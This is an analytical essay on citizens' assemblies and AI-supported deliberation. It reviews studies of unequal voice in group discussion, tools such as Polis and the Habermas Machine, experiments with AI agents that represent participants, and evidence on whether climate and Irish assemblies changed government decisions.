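A group with equal numbers of graduates and non-graduates might rate automated benefit checks from 0 to 10. If the graduates start at an average of 8 and the others at 4, the group's average is 6. If everyone ends up at 6, the group has homogenised. If the average rises to 7, the group has polarised, because its average has moved further from the midpoint of 5, and the graduates have dominated it, because the average has moved towards their starting view.

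Luskin and colleagues found no strong or routine distortion. Opinions within groups tended to become slightly more alike, but the group averages moved slightly towards the middle of the scale and slightly away from the views of the advantaged members. The result favours Deliberative Polls, though James Fishkin, who developed the format, co-wrote the paper. An average over many groups can also hide serious distortions in a few of them. The test for domination could also miss some of the harm of unequal speech. If the non-graduates say nothing, they lose their chance to persuade the graduates, but the group's average may not move at all.

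Women were at a clearer disadvantage in the village assemblies of Tamil Nadu, in southern India. These are open meetings, required by India's constitution, where residents raise local needs and question officials. Ramya Parthasarathy, Vijayendra Rao and Nethra Palaniswamy analysed transcripts of them with language-processing software in *Deliberative Democracy in an Unequal World* (2019). Residents did challenge their officials and demand information, but women were less likely than men to speak, to set the topic of conversation and to get a relevant answer from an official. Some villages were required to have a woman as council president. This made little difference to whether women spoke, but it made officials more likely to respond to what women said.

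The American experiment and the Indian transcripts both show that women can be present and still have less of a voice. The Deliberative Polls do not contradict this, because Luskin and colleagues measured something else. There is also good reason to expect less inequality in a Deliberative Poll, since trained moderators lead the groups and participants give their final opinions in a confidential questionnaire, so nobody needs to win a vote. The American groups had no moderator and had to make a joint decision about real money. The Indian villagers spoke in front of their neighbours to officials who had power over local services. Because facilitation, voting and setting all differ between the three studies, comparing them cannot show which matters most. Only the voting rule was randomly assigned, and only in the American experiment.

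### Remedies for unequal voice

Facilitation is the most common remedy, but the evidence for it here is indirect. Deliberative Polls have moderators and show little distortion, but Luskin and colleagues had no unmoderated polls for comparison. In their workbook, Leslie and colleagues recommend a "power-aware" approach, in which facilitators watch for differences in education and status that keep people quiet, and offer training or technical help to those who have lacked it. This advice is reasonable, but they do not test it there.

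Speaking rules, such as going round the table or limiting each turn, equalise speaking time more directly. Using a statistical model, Karpowitz and colleagues estimate that a member who speaks for 20% of the discussion gets about 50% more votes for most influential person than a similar member who speaks for 13%. But a rule that raised someone's share from 13% to 20% might have a smaller effect, because people who choose to speak more may also be more persuasive, and listeners can ignore someone who speaks only because it is her turn.

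Unanimity has the best experimental support, but only for women in the minority. The experiment does not show whether it would help other groups, such as people with little education. Unanimity also lets one member block a decision and can pressure the last dissenter to give in. An assembly of 100 people could hardly use it for every recommendation. It might work in small drafting groups, with DemocracyNext's threshold of 75–80% for the final vote.

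The evidence for separate preliminary meetings is mixed. In the American experiment, women in all-female groups spoke for longer than women in mixed groups with a female majority, while men did not benefit similarly from all-male groups. *Unheard Voices* (Parthasarathy, Rao and Palaniswamy, 2017) evaluates a project in Tamil Nadu that organised women into self-help groups. These women were more likely to attend the village assembly and to speak there than women in similar villages without the project, and they spoke for longer. But there was no sign that they had more influence over the agenda or got more relevant answers from officials.

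People who agree with one another may become more extreme if they meet separately. Kimmo Grönlund, Kaisa Herne and Maija Setälä tested this in *Does Enclave Deliberation Polarize Opinions?* (2015) by assigning people in Finland to discuss immigration in either like-minded or mixed groups, with facilitators and rules for respectful discussion. The like-minded groups did not generally polarise. Organisers who hold separate meetings should therefore give them the same facilitation and balanced information as the main meeting.

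The Indian results suggest that speaking and being heard need different remedies. Self-help groups got more women to speak, while reserving the village presidency for a woman meant that more of them got an answer. In an assembly on AI, the equivalent of reserving the presidency would be changing who receives the recommendations, or requiring a reply to particular points that claimants or workers raised.

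### A citizens' jury on AI in Brussels

In *Deliberating the algorithmic future*, Pop Stefanija and Heyman (2026) give an unusually frank account of how these problems affected a jury they helped to organise. The jury considered an imaginary AI system that would decide which households in Brussels got electricity during a power shortage. Pop Stefanija and Heyman judged the jury by its epistemic justice, meaning how fairly it treated people as sources of knowledge. The philosopher Miranda Fricker distinguishes two kinds of epistemic injustice. Testimonial injustice occurs when prejudice leads listeners to give someone's word too little weight. Hermeneutical injustice occurs when people lack the concepts they need to make sense of their own experience.

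The jury made some progress on both. Its members needed no expertise, and about a third of the programme was for learning. They also wrote short stories about life with the system, which helped them imagine how it would affect people in different situations. When they had to choose which of two fictional households should get electricity, they appealed to solidarity and vulnerability. The discussion suggested that some of these choices might be too complex for an AI system.

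But the range of knowledge was narrow. The organisers recruited 100 volunteers through online and street campaigns and selected 20. Fourteen came to the first of the three eight-hour sessions, 12 to the second and nine to the last, although they were paid. The only expert witnesses were a computer scientist and a legal scholar. Members of local energy-sharing projects could have described how neighbours already divide up electricity, but the organisers did not include them, partly for practical reasons and partly because of their own assumptions about who counts as an expert.

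The jury was part of a research project on AI, so the researchers narrowed its remit further by telling the facilitators to discourage jurors from asking whether the city should use AI for this purpose at all. One juror complained about this in a questionnaire afterwards. The instruction was especially unfortunate because the jurors' discussion had raised doubts about whether an AI system could make such choices.

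The jurors' knowledge also had little chance of altering the technology. Nobody had yet collected data for the system, built a model or planned to use one. In principle this is the best time to influence a design, but the jurors repeatedly asked how the system would work and the organisers could not tell them. The jury produced seven principles, including fairness, privacy and transparency, which Pop Stefanija and Heyman admit look much like the lists that companies and experts write without a jury. That comparison is a little harsh, because the jurors also wanted the system to check a household's situation before cutting off its power and to take users' objections into account. Both demands would constrain a real design, but none existed, and nobody was obliged to meet the demands.

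Pop Stefanija and Heyman suggest that juries might do better when they consider a more mature technology. For example, if a welfare office had already tested its software on a thousand old claims, jurors could examine the mistakes and hear from the people affected. The office could promise not to sign the final contract until it had replied to the jury. But by then it would have spent money on the software and would find it harder to accept a recommendation not to use it. To reduce this problem, it could ask one jury before the test whether it needs such a system, and another jury afterwards whether the system is good enough.

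## How software lets more people take part

Two juries of average size would tell the welfare office what 68 people think after learning about the software, but tens of thousands may claim benefits from the office. They could not all take part in one discussion. In an hour, ten people can speak for six minutes each, while a thousand would get 3.6 seconds each.

James Fishkin describes a trilemma between equality, mass participation and deliberation. A referendum includes everyone and counts them equally, but voters don't have to think the issue through. An open online forum lets many people argue, but organised groups can dominate it. A Deliberative Poll offers equality and careful discussion to only a few hundred people. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) explores whether AI could ease this trade-off. It gives the example of the American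 system for allocating donated kidneys, which patients, experts and advocates redesigned through public consultation. The result won wide praise, but the process took 20 years.

### Polis

Polis widens participation by replacing conversation with votes on short statements. Taiwan's government used it when deciding how to regulate Uber, and Anthropic used it to collect principles for a language model. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), who develop the software, explain the method in *Polis*:

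1. The convenor describes the topic and writes some opening statements.
2. Participants see one statement at a time and agree, disagree or pass. They can add short statements of their own but cannot reply to anyone else's.
3. The software records the votes in a table, with a row for each person and a column for each statement. It fills the gaps with the average vote on that statement and generally leaves out people who cast fewer than seven votes.
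4. It turns the table into a two-dimensional map, on which people who vote alike are close together, and divides them into between two and five groups.
5. For each statement, it estimates the share of each group that agrees and multiplies the shares together. The statements with the highest products count as common ground.

Suppose 1,000 residents discuss the benefit software, and Polis finds a group of 900 who have never claimed benefits and a group of 100 who have. Statement A is "Stop payments as soon as the software flags a claim." Statement B is "Stop payments only after an official has checked the claim."

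| | Support among the 900 | Support among the 100 | Support among all 1,000 | Group shares multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement A | 95% | 10% | 86.5% | 0.095 |
| Statement B | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.49 |

Statement A wins a simple majority vote easily, but B wins on Polis's measure because multiplication punishes a statement that any group rejects.

This protects the claimants only if they form a group of their own. Suppose a dispute about taxes divides the residents more sharply, so that Polis finds two groups of 500 with 50 claimants in each. Support for A is now 86.5% in both groups, so its score is 0.865 × 0.865, or about 0.75. B still scores 0.49. Nobody has changed their mind about either statement, but A now wins and the scores no longer show the claimants' objection.

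In *It Takes Three to Converse*, Gelauff (2026) analysed 119 Polis conversations and found that about three quarters of those with a recorded number of groups had only two. Gelauff then regrouped the final votes in 112 of the conversations, again allowing two to five groups. The number of groups rose in 33 conversations and fell in nine. Neither count is necessarily right, but a claimant has reason to worry if her group's existence depends on how the grouping is calculated. She could run a new analysis of the published votes, but she could not check the original grouping, because Polis starts each calculation from the previous one and does not publish the intermediate steps.

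An alternative is to choose the groups in advance. The method in *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) scores a response by its lowest level of support among several demographic groups, such as age groups or religions. Statement A would score only 10% if the organisers had listed claimants as a group. But as with quotas, the organisers would have to know beforehand which groups matter.

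Polis is also more likely to show people statements that have already attracted agreement. Other things being equal, a statement that its first ten voters all supported is 121 times as likely to come up next as one that they all opposed. So if only claimants would recognise a complaint, Polis could start showing it less often before many of them had seen it. Gelauff found that a bug had disabled this weighting from March 2025 to July 2026.

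The convenor also influences the conversation. In Gelauff's sample, convenors wrote a median of 23 opening statements and rejected about 45% of the statements participants submitted, though the share was lower in a typical conversation. Polis does not notify participants when their statements are rejected. Rejected statements that had already received votes had drawn more passes than other statements but not significantly more disagreement, which suggests that convenors mostly removed unclear or irrelevant statements rather than unpopular ones.

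Polis can reach a lot of people. Aufstehen, a German left-wing movement, attracted more than 33,000 participants on Polis in 2018, although half of the conversations in the sample had 332 participants or fewer. The typical participant cast 28 votes in about four minutes, and fewer than one in ten came back for a second session. Taking part in this way is closer to answering an opinion poll whose respondents can write some of the questions than to deliberating. Polis can still help an assembly decide what to discuss. Austria's climate assembly ran five Polis conversations with more than 5,000 participants alongside its meetings.

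### The Habermas Machine

Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine, a system of language models, to write a statement that a whole group can endorse. Its name refers to the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that agreement would emerge if rational people deliberated under ideal conditions. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it on British residents, usually in groups of five. A round on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16 took about 15 minutes:

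1. Each member privately wrote a paragraph with an opinion and reasons for it.
2. One model drafted 16 possible group statements. A second model used the members' paragraphs to predict how each of them would rank the drafts, and the software held a simulated election and kept the winner.
3. The software repeated this to produce four winners. The members ranked them, and the top one became the group's initial statement.
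4. Members privately criticised that statement. The machine wrote revised versions, and the members voted again.

The experiments involved 5,734 people. In one, 75 groups compared the machine's statements with those of a member whom the researchers had trained as a mediator and offered a bonus, and preferred the machine's 56% of the time. The mediators were not professionals, so this was a fairly weak test. In other groups, members preferred the revised statement to the initial one about two thirds of the time.

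Members' views also moved closer together. The researchers measured agreement as the difference between the shares on each side, so a group that splits four to one scores 60 points and a group that splits three to two scores 20. Average agreement rose by about eight points, but it did not change in groups whose members only read one another's opinions. Views converged similarly in rounds that the human mediator won, so the cause may be mediation in general rather than AI.

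The results for minorities were encouraging on average. Where members disagreed, 29% held the minority view. That view had a weight of 29% in the initial statements and 36% in the revised ones. But the majority still gained supporters in more rounds than the minority did.

A virtual assembly of 200 people, representative of the British population, met for three one-hour sessions without expert witnesses. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, while views on Brexit did not change.

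These experiments used a small language model that was already dated. Current models write much better, so later work has focused on problems that better writing does not solve, starting with the voting rule. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model drafts 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority. If members see the neutral statements as interchangeable and a slight majority prefers the insult, the insult wins, and good average results across many groups do not help this minority.

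Chooi and colleagues propose a proportional veto. Roughly, a coalition with 30% of the members could block a statement if they all preferred the same 70% of the possible statements to it. A smaller coalition would need to prefer a larger share. In the example, a 2% minority could block the insult because its members prefer the other 99% of the drafts. The veto guarantees protection that the Habermas Machine only tends to provide, though so far the researchers have tested it only on AI-simulated preferences.

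Scale is another problem. The machine's developers had tested it only on small groups. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues warn that a statement meant to please thousands might be bland, and that it would be hard to check whether the AI had invented some of the opinions behind it. They suggest splitting 1,000 residents into 100 virtual tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the tables' statements in stages. People could inspect the statement at every stage. But if each table had one claimant, all 100 could be outvoted at their separate tables before anyone noticed how many there were.

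Some critics object to making consensus the goal. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe argues that Habermas never said deliberation should aim at consensus. An accurate record of the disagreement between a claimant and a software vendor may well serve them better than a paragraph both can accept.

### Several statements instead of one

Generative social choice can produce such a record by using AI to find a small set of statements that represents a population proportionally. *Generative Social Choice* (2023) defines proportionality by matching each statement to an equal number of people, so if 1,000 people are to have ten statements, each statement is matched to 100 people. The set fails if at least 100 people would all rate some other statement at or above a certain level, but all rate the statements they were matched to below that level.

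Unlike Polis, this method does not need to identify the claimants as a group first. But its protection depends on the number of statements. Deaf people who make up 2% of a city would need a set of 50 statements for the same guarantee. A follow-up, *Generative Social Choice* (2025), adds that the space each opinion gets should match how common it is, because two statements of equal length can make a 90–10 split look like an even one.

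The mathematical guarantee also depends on the AI correctly predicting how much people would like statements they have never seen. Tessler and colleagues note that language models may predict less accurately for people who don't write in standard English. If the model wrongly predicts what the claimants would like, the set may not actually be proportional.

### Summaries and facilitators

Organisers often just want a summary of the comments they receive. For *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), researchers collected 3,000 opinions from Americans on ten questions and had 18 language models summarise them. The summaries systematically under-represented minority views, and the order in which the models received the opinions affected the results. The researchers scored the summaries with another model, which agreed only moderately with human judges, and AI has improved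 since then. But *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026), which supports using such tools, still treats under-representation and order effects as serious problems.

In Weinberg's example, 10,000 people comment on a transit plan and 200 of them describe its effects on an immigrant neighbourhood. Summarising software may file their concerns under "community impact" or drop them. A human official could make the same mistake, so a fair test would compare the software's summaries with human ones. Weinberg would bar any tool that preserves rare views less well than people do, and would let participants see how a tool had classified their comments and report mistakes.

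AI can also join the discussion as a facilitator. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment with 96 Koreans in groups of three senior members and one junior. In some groups, an AI system posted its own counterarguments, which improved the atmosphere and members' satisfaction. In others, the junior could send objections privately, and the AI reworded and posted them without revealing the author. Juniors took part more, but they felt less safe and less satisfied, because the seniors discounted the messages as machine-written. The AI had reduced one kind of internal exclusion, the juniors' fear of speaking, but created another, the seniors' dismissal of what they said.

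AI facilitation may also affect who turns up. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation that AI would facilitate, especially if they were sceptical of AI. This would be a particular problem for an assembly about AI, because many critics of AI could decide not to join.

### AI agents that speak for people

Even with a perfect facilitator, participants would have to read, write and come back as the discussion developed. *Habermolt* (2026) identifies this demand on their attention as the limit on systems such as Polis and the Habermas Machine, and proposes that people delegate the deliberation to AI representatives.

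Anthis and colleagues, a team from Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, ran a large test of this idea. They recruited 746 Americans, with quotas for age, gender, race and political affiliation. Each person went through three processes in random order. Each process involved dividing a budget among four priorities in an area of AI safety. For privacy, for instance, the priorities included limits on government surveillance and personal ownership of data.

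| Process | What the participant did | Who discussed the budget | Average satisfaction (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct discussion | Wrote messages in the discussion | The participant and four AI agents playing other people | 7.6 |
| Pluralistic agents | Gave an interview to an AI agent | The participant's agent and other agents | 6.9 |
| Single AI | Gave an interview to one AI model | Nobody; the model wrote the budget alone | 6.1 |

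People liked speaking for themselves best. The agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness, where the remaining difference was not statistically significant. The satisfaction figure comes from a questionnaire that participants filled in after each process. The agents closed a little over half of the gap when participants compared all three processes at the end, and about 40% on ratings given during the discussions.

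Participants generally thought their agents had represented them accurately, but some missed having control. One wrote, "I felt like my agent was steamrolled." Participants changed their own preferred budgets a little more after direct discussion (by 15.4 percentage points on average) than after sending an agent (13.9 points). That matters because someone who sends an agent misses part of the discussion that might change their views.

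The comparison has a large gap, since none of the three processes included a second human. It shows how people feel about talking to AI agents or being represented among them, but not whether Denise would accept a result that her agent had negotiated with the agents of real insurers. When the researchers asked participants to choose between agents and a discussion with other people, participants split evenly, but they had not tried the discussion.

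To see what gives an agent influence, the team also ran 5,947 deliberations in which AI models played both the people and their representatives, and compared each simulated person's preferred budget with the group's final one. If someone wanted to split the money 40/30/20/10 and the group chose 25/25/25/25, a fifth of the money had moved, so the similarity was 80 points. Agents had more influence when they were instructed to write longer messages or be less cooperative, when they stated preferences in numbers, and when they spoke later. Exaggerating those numbers worked less well than stating them honestly. Instructions to argue more analytically had no significant effect. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 had more influence than those on four rival models, and agents on Mistral Large had less.

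These results may be the study's most important for structural justice. If people bring their own agents, an insurer can pay for the most persuasive model and hire someone to write its instructions, while Denise may use whatever is free. People who received less cooperative agents also liked the process better relative to direct discussion, so participants would probably choose such agents if they could. Four in five said they were at least moderately worried about this kind of manipulation.

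An organiser can prevent much of it by giving everyone the same model, limiting the length of messages and randomising the speaking order. Anthis and colleagues similarly suggest giving each agent a fixed number of turns to use at any point, but have not tested this. Even with equal agents, a person who can explain clearly what she wants would have an advantage, because her interview would give her agent more information.

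Agents can also agree too easily. In an earlier round of 1,000 simulated deliberations, they wrote policies on how to govern groups of AI agents, and every discussion ended at the first opportunity because they already agreed. An organiser who relied on written statements could easily mistake this politeness for consensus. The team switched to budgets because more money for one priority means less for another.

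### Who runs the software, and whom it may replace

A small number of AI laboratories and civic technology firms control most of the infrastructure for AI-supported deliberation, according to Weinberg. They can change how it works or withdraw it, and public bodies often lack the staff to inspect it. These tools have no established standard comparable to the international monitoring norms for election technology. The concern is greater when the subject is AI. Google DeepMind, which built the Habermas Machine and took part in the study of agents, would have an interest in the result of any assembly on how fast laboratories should develop AI. Nothing suggests that it biased either system, and the 2024 experiments found no sign that biased statements had caused the assembly's changes of opinion, but an assembly should not have to rely on the goodwill of a company it may want to restrain.

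Open-source software reduces this dependence. A city can run its own copy of Polis, and Gelauff could find the bug because the code was public. Governments also have time to set rules before the tools become routine. The OECD's *Mapping the risks and challenges of using AI for citizen participation* found that 32 of the 50 cases it examined were pilots or one-off projects. It also warns that digital processes can exclude older people and those with poor internet access, and that AI handles some languages much worse than others. Paper forms, telephone interviews and human interpreters would help, although they would reduce the savings that made the software attractive.

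The cheapest option would be to simulate the public and consult nobody. The OECD thinks governments should not treat simulations as a substitute for involving citizens, though it sees a possible use in representing future generations, who cannot speak for themselves. Rehearsing a discussion with simulated people before the real one also seems harmless. But while Denise can correct or dismiss an agent that has interviewed her, no claims handler has authorised a simulated one, which has no job to lose if it accepts a bad deal.

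## Whether citizens' assemblies change government decisions

The members of a citizens' assembly can turn down a bad deal, but they usually can't make a government accept a good one. Their influence depends on what politicians and officials do with their advice. Jacquet and Van der Does (2020), in *Deliberation and Policy-Making*, reviewed 131 publications on the consequences of minipublics and found that researchers had looked for three different things:

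- Agreement with decisions means that a later policy matches a recommendation. The review found 105 publications that discussed this.
- Consideration means that politicians, officials, journalists or campaigners take notice of the minipublic, whatever they then decide. In Alberta, the media almost ignored a citizens' panel on energy and climate, but the local council and its staff considered the recommendations carefully when they discussed a new energy strategy. The review found 128 publications on consideration.
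- Structural change means a lasting change in the rules or habits of policy-making. Canadian citizens' juries on animal-to-human transplants had no clear effect on policy at the time, but health officials later developed standard procedures for involving the public. Only 16 publications discussed changes of this kind, which can take years to appear. The researchers in the Canadian case interviewed people a decade after the juries.

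A match between government decisions and participants' views is not, alone, strong evidence that the participants influenced the government. After a Deliberative Poll on Canadian energy policy, the government's decisions matched the participants' views, but a detailed study found that the decisions had come from bargaining among politicians and stakeholders, and that the poll had made very little difference.

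Counting adopted recommendations can overstate an assembly's influence, because a government may adopt only what it had planned anyway, as with the council that had already drafted its rule on housing benefit. Counting can also miss influence when a government adopts a much weaker version of a new idea, which it would not have done without the assembly.

### Six climate assemblies

In their study of about 490 recommendations, Pfeffer and colleagues compared the ambition of climate assemblies with that of governments and also tried to measure the assemblies' counterfactual impact directly. Two-thirds of the recommendations went beyond existing policy, so the assemblies had ample opportunity to change it.

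For each recommendation, two researchers compared government policy before and after the assembly. They asked whether the government would have made the same decision at the same time if the assembly had never met. They drew on 410 documents, such as laws, strategies and official replies, and on interviews and surveys with 76 people with inside knowledge, including ministry officials who had worked on the policies.

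The researchers then judged how likely this evidence would be if the recommendation had made a difference, and how likely if it had not. They gave very little weight to a government's statement that it had followed the assembly, because governments tend to write such statements in either case. They gave much more weight to a credible official's account of how the recommendation had changed a decision. They also gave much more weight to a law that closely followed the wording of a recommendation, if nobody had discussed the recommendation before and the measure was cheap and uncontroversial. When the evidence conflicted, they recorded the case as uncertain.

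| Assembly | Initiated or commissioned by | Members | Budget | Recommendations that changed a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, 2019–20 | Government | 150 | €4.5 million | 48 (33%) |
| United Kingdom, 2020 | Parliament | 108 | £520,000 | 0 |
| Scotland, 2020–21 | Parliament and government | 105 | £1.4 million | 0 |
| Germany, 2021 | Civil society | 160 | €1.9 million | 0 |
| Austria, 2022 | Citizens and government | 100 | €2 million | 1 (1%) |
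| Berlin, 2022 | Citizens and government | 100 | €450,000 | 2 (4%) |

A count of adopted recommendations can be misleading. Berlin's government said it had fully or partly adopted 43 of its assembly's 47 recommendations (91%), but the researchers found that only two had changed anything. Across the six assemblies, governments ignored or rejected just over half of the recommendations that had no impact, and most of the rest added nothing to what governments were already doing or planning.

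Recommendations that had an impact usually helped along something that had already begun. In 29 cases they added a substantial element to an existing plan, and in 29 they encouraged policymakers or sped up their work. Eight introduced an idea that policymakers had not seriously considered, and seven broke a political deadlock. Some recommendations had more than one of these effects. None made a government abandon a plan or reverse its position. This may be partly because climate assemblies are mostly asked to propose new measures, but it is still discouraging for anyone who hopes an assembly could stop a project that a government wants.

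The study's verdicts rest on judgements about events that never happened, and some of the people interviewed had a stake in the answer. It approached more than 450 experts and heard from 76. The researchers were uncertain whether 62 recommendations had changed a decision, but the main result would hold even if all 62 had, because the share with an impact would rise only from about 10% to 23%.

The timing matters more, because the researchers followed each assembly for one to three years, and effects can take much longer to appear than people expect (CAST, *Using citizens' assemblies to shape climate policy*, 2025). The study also measured decisions, so it cannot show whether officials carried them out or whether emissions fell. Large national assemblies are also not typical, and a town council may respond differently from a national government. *Citizen participation in climate politics*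 (Griessler, Alonso Raposo and colleagues, 2026) found 74 climate assemblies in Europe, of which 47 were local and only 11 national.

### The French climate convention

In 2018, a planned rise in fuel tax set off the yellow vest protests in France, some of them violent. President Emmanuel Macron responded by convening the Citizens' Convention for the Climate, a group of 150 people asked to propose ways of cutting emissions in a spirit of social justice. He promised to send their proposals to parliament or a referendum "without filter", and lawyers helped the members write them in a form that the state could adopt. He later told the government to draft a law based on the results.

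Lobby groups, ministries and members of parliament then fought many of the proposals. The government rejected 53% of the proposals and weakened or otherwise modified another 37%, according to figures from the political scientist Dimitri Courant cited in *Scaling Up?* (Germann, Marien and Muradova, 2022). The convention had proposed banning domestic flights wherever a train could make the journey in under four hours. The government reduced the limit to two and a half hours, so the ban covered only a few routes. One insider told Pfeffer's team that a proposal's fate depended on whether the opposition was "sufficiently violent and strong".

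Many people in France concluded that the convention had failed, and by the standard of Macron's promise it had. But it changed government decisions far more than any of the other five assemblies did. The resulting law requires France to halve, within ten years, the rate at which it builds over undeveloped land, and to end net loss of that land by 2050. Officials said the environment ministry had argued for this inside the government for years without success, and won because the proposal came from the convention. One estimated that the convention had moved the debate forward by a decade.

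Pfeffer and colleagues attribute the difference between France and the other countries mainly to political leadership and the power Macron delegated. His promise attracted journalists, campaigners and opposition parties, who protested each time the government weakened a proposal, and this pressure strengthened the environment ministry. The order of work also mattered, because French officials wrote a law from the recommendations, whereas officials in Berlin added recommendations to an existing plan.

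The other assemblies lacked a sponsor with enough power. Parliament commissioned the British assembly, and the government had little involvement in it. Germany's assembly had no official standing. Austria's became known as a Green party project, and the Greens' conservative coalition partners openly criticised it. Scotland's had an advanced design, but some members of the government felt that parliament had imposed it on them, so a good process was evidently not enough.

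The explanation is plausible, but it relies heavily on one case, France, which also had the largest budget, legal drafters and a recent uprising. No other country in the study had this combination. Macron may have delegated power because he already wanted stronger climate policy, or because the protests had left him few options. Either reason would have made new measures more likely even without his promise. The officials' accounts of particular ministry disputes are better evidence that the convention mattered than the comparison between countries is.

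### The Irish assemblies on marriage and abortion

Advocates of citizens' assemblies cite Ireland more often than any other country. Its Constitutional Convention, which met from 2012 to 2014, consisted of 66 citizens, 33 politicians and a chair. In 2013, 79% of its voting members supported allowing same-sex couples to marry. The government held a referendum in 2015, and 62% of voters approved the change. A later Citizens' Assembly had 99 citizens and a judge as chair. In 2017, 64% of its voting members supported allowing abortion without requiring a reason, at least early in pregnancy. A parliamentary committee examined the proposals, and in 2018, 66% of voters chose to remove the constitutional ban.

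Pfeffer explains that many politicians already accepted that the law had to change but feared losing votes if they proposed the change themselves. The assemblies let them share the responsibility with ordinary people.

Pfeffer and Newig, in *Political embedding of climate assemblies*, argue that politicians' strategic use of assemblies can be good as long as nobody manipulates the deliberation. If politicians don't try to use an assembly, they probably consider it irrelevant, which makes it irrelevant in practice. But a minister can also use an assembly to delay a decision or to share the blame for a bad one.

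It is hard to establish what would have happened without the convention and the assembly. Polls showed majority support for same-sex marriage before the convention met, so a referendum might have passed anyway, perhaps a few years later. The case for influence is stronger on abortion, because the assembly's proposals were more liberal than many politicians had expected. The assembly probably affected the content of the abortion reform as well as its timing.

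Ireland's two famous assemblies had an easier task than the French convention. Each Irish reform could be put to voters as a yes-or-no question, and Ireland can change its constitution only by referendum. Once voters had approved a reform, no ministry could quietly weaken it. The French convention produced about 150 proposals, each of which could face opposition from a different ministry.

A referendum does not guarantee that an assembly's proposal will be adopted. British Columbia's assembly proposed a new electoral system in 2004, and 58% of voters supported it the next year, but the government had required 60%. Irish politicians have also ignored assembly proposals when it suited them, including one for fixed-term parliaments.

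### Which proposals authorities adopt

Critics often accuse governments of cherry-picking the proposals they already liked. In *Cherry-picking participation*, Font, Smith and colleagues (2018) tested this by following 571 proposals from 39 local processes in three regions of Spain, using official documents and 162 interviews. Few of these processes resembled a citizens' assembly. They included strategic plans, advisory councils, one-off consultations and participatory budgets, in which residents help decide how to spend public money.

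The local authorities fully implemented 36% of the proposals, modified or partly implemented 32%, and rejected or never acted on 32%. Only four of the 39 processes had all of their sampled proposals implemented in full. A statistical model then estimated how much each characteristic affected a proposal's chances when the others stayed the same:

| Characteristic | Chance of full implementation with it | Chance without it |
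|---|---|---|
| Strong support from both politicians and civil servants | 46% | 17% |
| Low cost rather than high cost | 49% | 24% |
| Money available from outside the authority | 49% | 31% |
| Fits existing policy | 42% | 26% |
| Comes from a participatory budget | 51% | 30% |
| Comes from a high-quality process | 45% | 24% |

A high-quality process has facilitators, good information and outside consultants. This result is more encouraging for organisers than the climate study's, though an authority that pays for all three may simply be more committed to acting on the results. The municipality's size and wealth made no significant difference.

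If a citizens' jury on benefit software recommends clearer letters to claimants and ten more officials to review refusals, the government is much more likely to adopt the letters. They cost little, and no one in the welfare office has a reason to oppose them. But the extra officials would do more for someone whose payments had stopped by mistake. The government could therefore adopt 50% of the jury's recommendations without solving the claimant's main problem.

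Officials in the Spanish study may have acted in good faith. A council has good reason to turn down a proposal it cannot afford, and civil servants may oppose an idea because it would not work. Authorities also implemented about a quarter of the proposals that challenged existing policy. But the proposals most likely to survive were often those that would change the least. Font and colleagues did not estimate what the councils would have done without the participants, so the 36% figure measures uptake rather than impact.

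### What the wider public thinks

An assembly could also influence decisions indirectly, by changing people's minds or making them more willing to accept a decision. The evidence for this comes largely from survey experiments, which isolate causes well but describe imaginary assemblies.

Germann and colleagues surveyed 1,309 people in Ireland, where most voters have heard of citizens' assemblies. They asked each person for an opinion on a basic income of €200 a week, then described a fictional decision that went against that opinion. Some versions had no assembly, while in others an assembly had advised for or against the decision. Parliament made the final decision in half of the versions, and voters made it by referendum in the rest. Participants rated how fair the process was, and how willing they were to accept the result, on scales from 0 to 10.

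| Change to the process | Effect on perceived fairness | Effect on acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Assembly whose advice prevailed | +0.96 | +0.58 |
| Assembly whose advice was overturned | +0.45 | +0.14 (not significant) |
| Referendum instead of parliament | +1.49 | +1.17 |

When parliament or the voters overturned the assembly's advice, people still thought the process a little fairer, but they were no more willing to accept the result. Which of the two overturned it made no significant difference. The benefits appeared mainly among people who distrusted politicians, who are also the most likely to notice a broken promise.

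The comparison is harder to interpret because every participant got a decision they opposed. Whenever the government followed the assembly's advice, the assembly had therefore disagreed with the participant too. Some people may have accepted the decision more readily because well-informed fellow citizens had reached the opposite view, and not because the government had listened.

The experiment found no sign that ignoring an assembly was worse than never holding one, but *Mini-publics, lack of representativeness and legitimacy beliefs* cites a 2023 study by van Dijk and Lefevere in which the gain in legitimacy turned into a loss when the government did not follow the advice. A government that expects to reject an assembly's recommendations would therefore be unwise to convene it to gain public trust.

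Assemblies do not seem unusually persuasive either. Pfeffer, Kristinn Már Ársælsson and John Gastil tested this in surveys of more than 6,000 Americans between 2021 and 2024, and in one German survey. Participants read an argument for a carbon tax that would cost the average consumer about $50 a month. The researchers varied whether the argument came from a citizens' assembly, the government, an environmental group or, in later surveys, a consortium of scientists.

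About 30% of the people who learned the price without reading an argument became less supportive. Among people who read an argument, the share who became less supportive was about four percentage points smaller, and the share who became more supportive was seven points larger. But the assembly persuaded people only about as well as the government or the environmental group did, and less well than scientists. In the 2022 survey, the scientists' estimated effect was 60% larger than the assembly's, and it was no weaker among Republicans, whom the researchers had expected to resist.

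Another version of the tax, which would redistribute money from rich households to poor ones, had more support to begin with. Arguments for it increased both support and opposition, and on average only the scientists' endorsement had a significant effect.

The American participants read a few paragraphs about a fictional assembly, in a country where such assemblies are rare. A real one that dominated the news for months might persuade more people. It would also cost far more than a press release from scientists, so persuasion alone is a poor reason to hold one. An assembly may still be useful when nobody else with a large audience will argue for an unpopular measure, though scientists and campaigners are usually willing to do so even when governments are not.

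### A more favourable review

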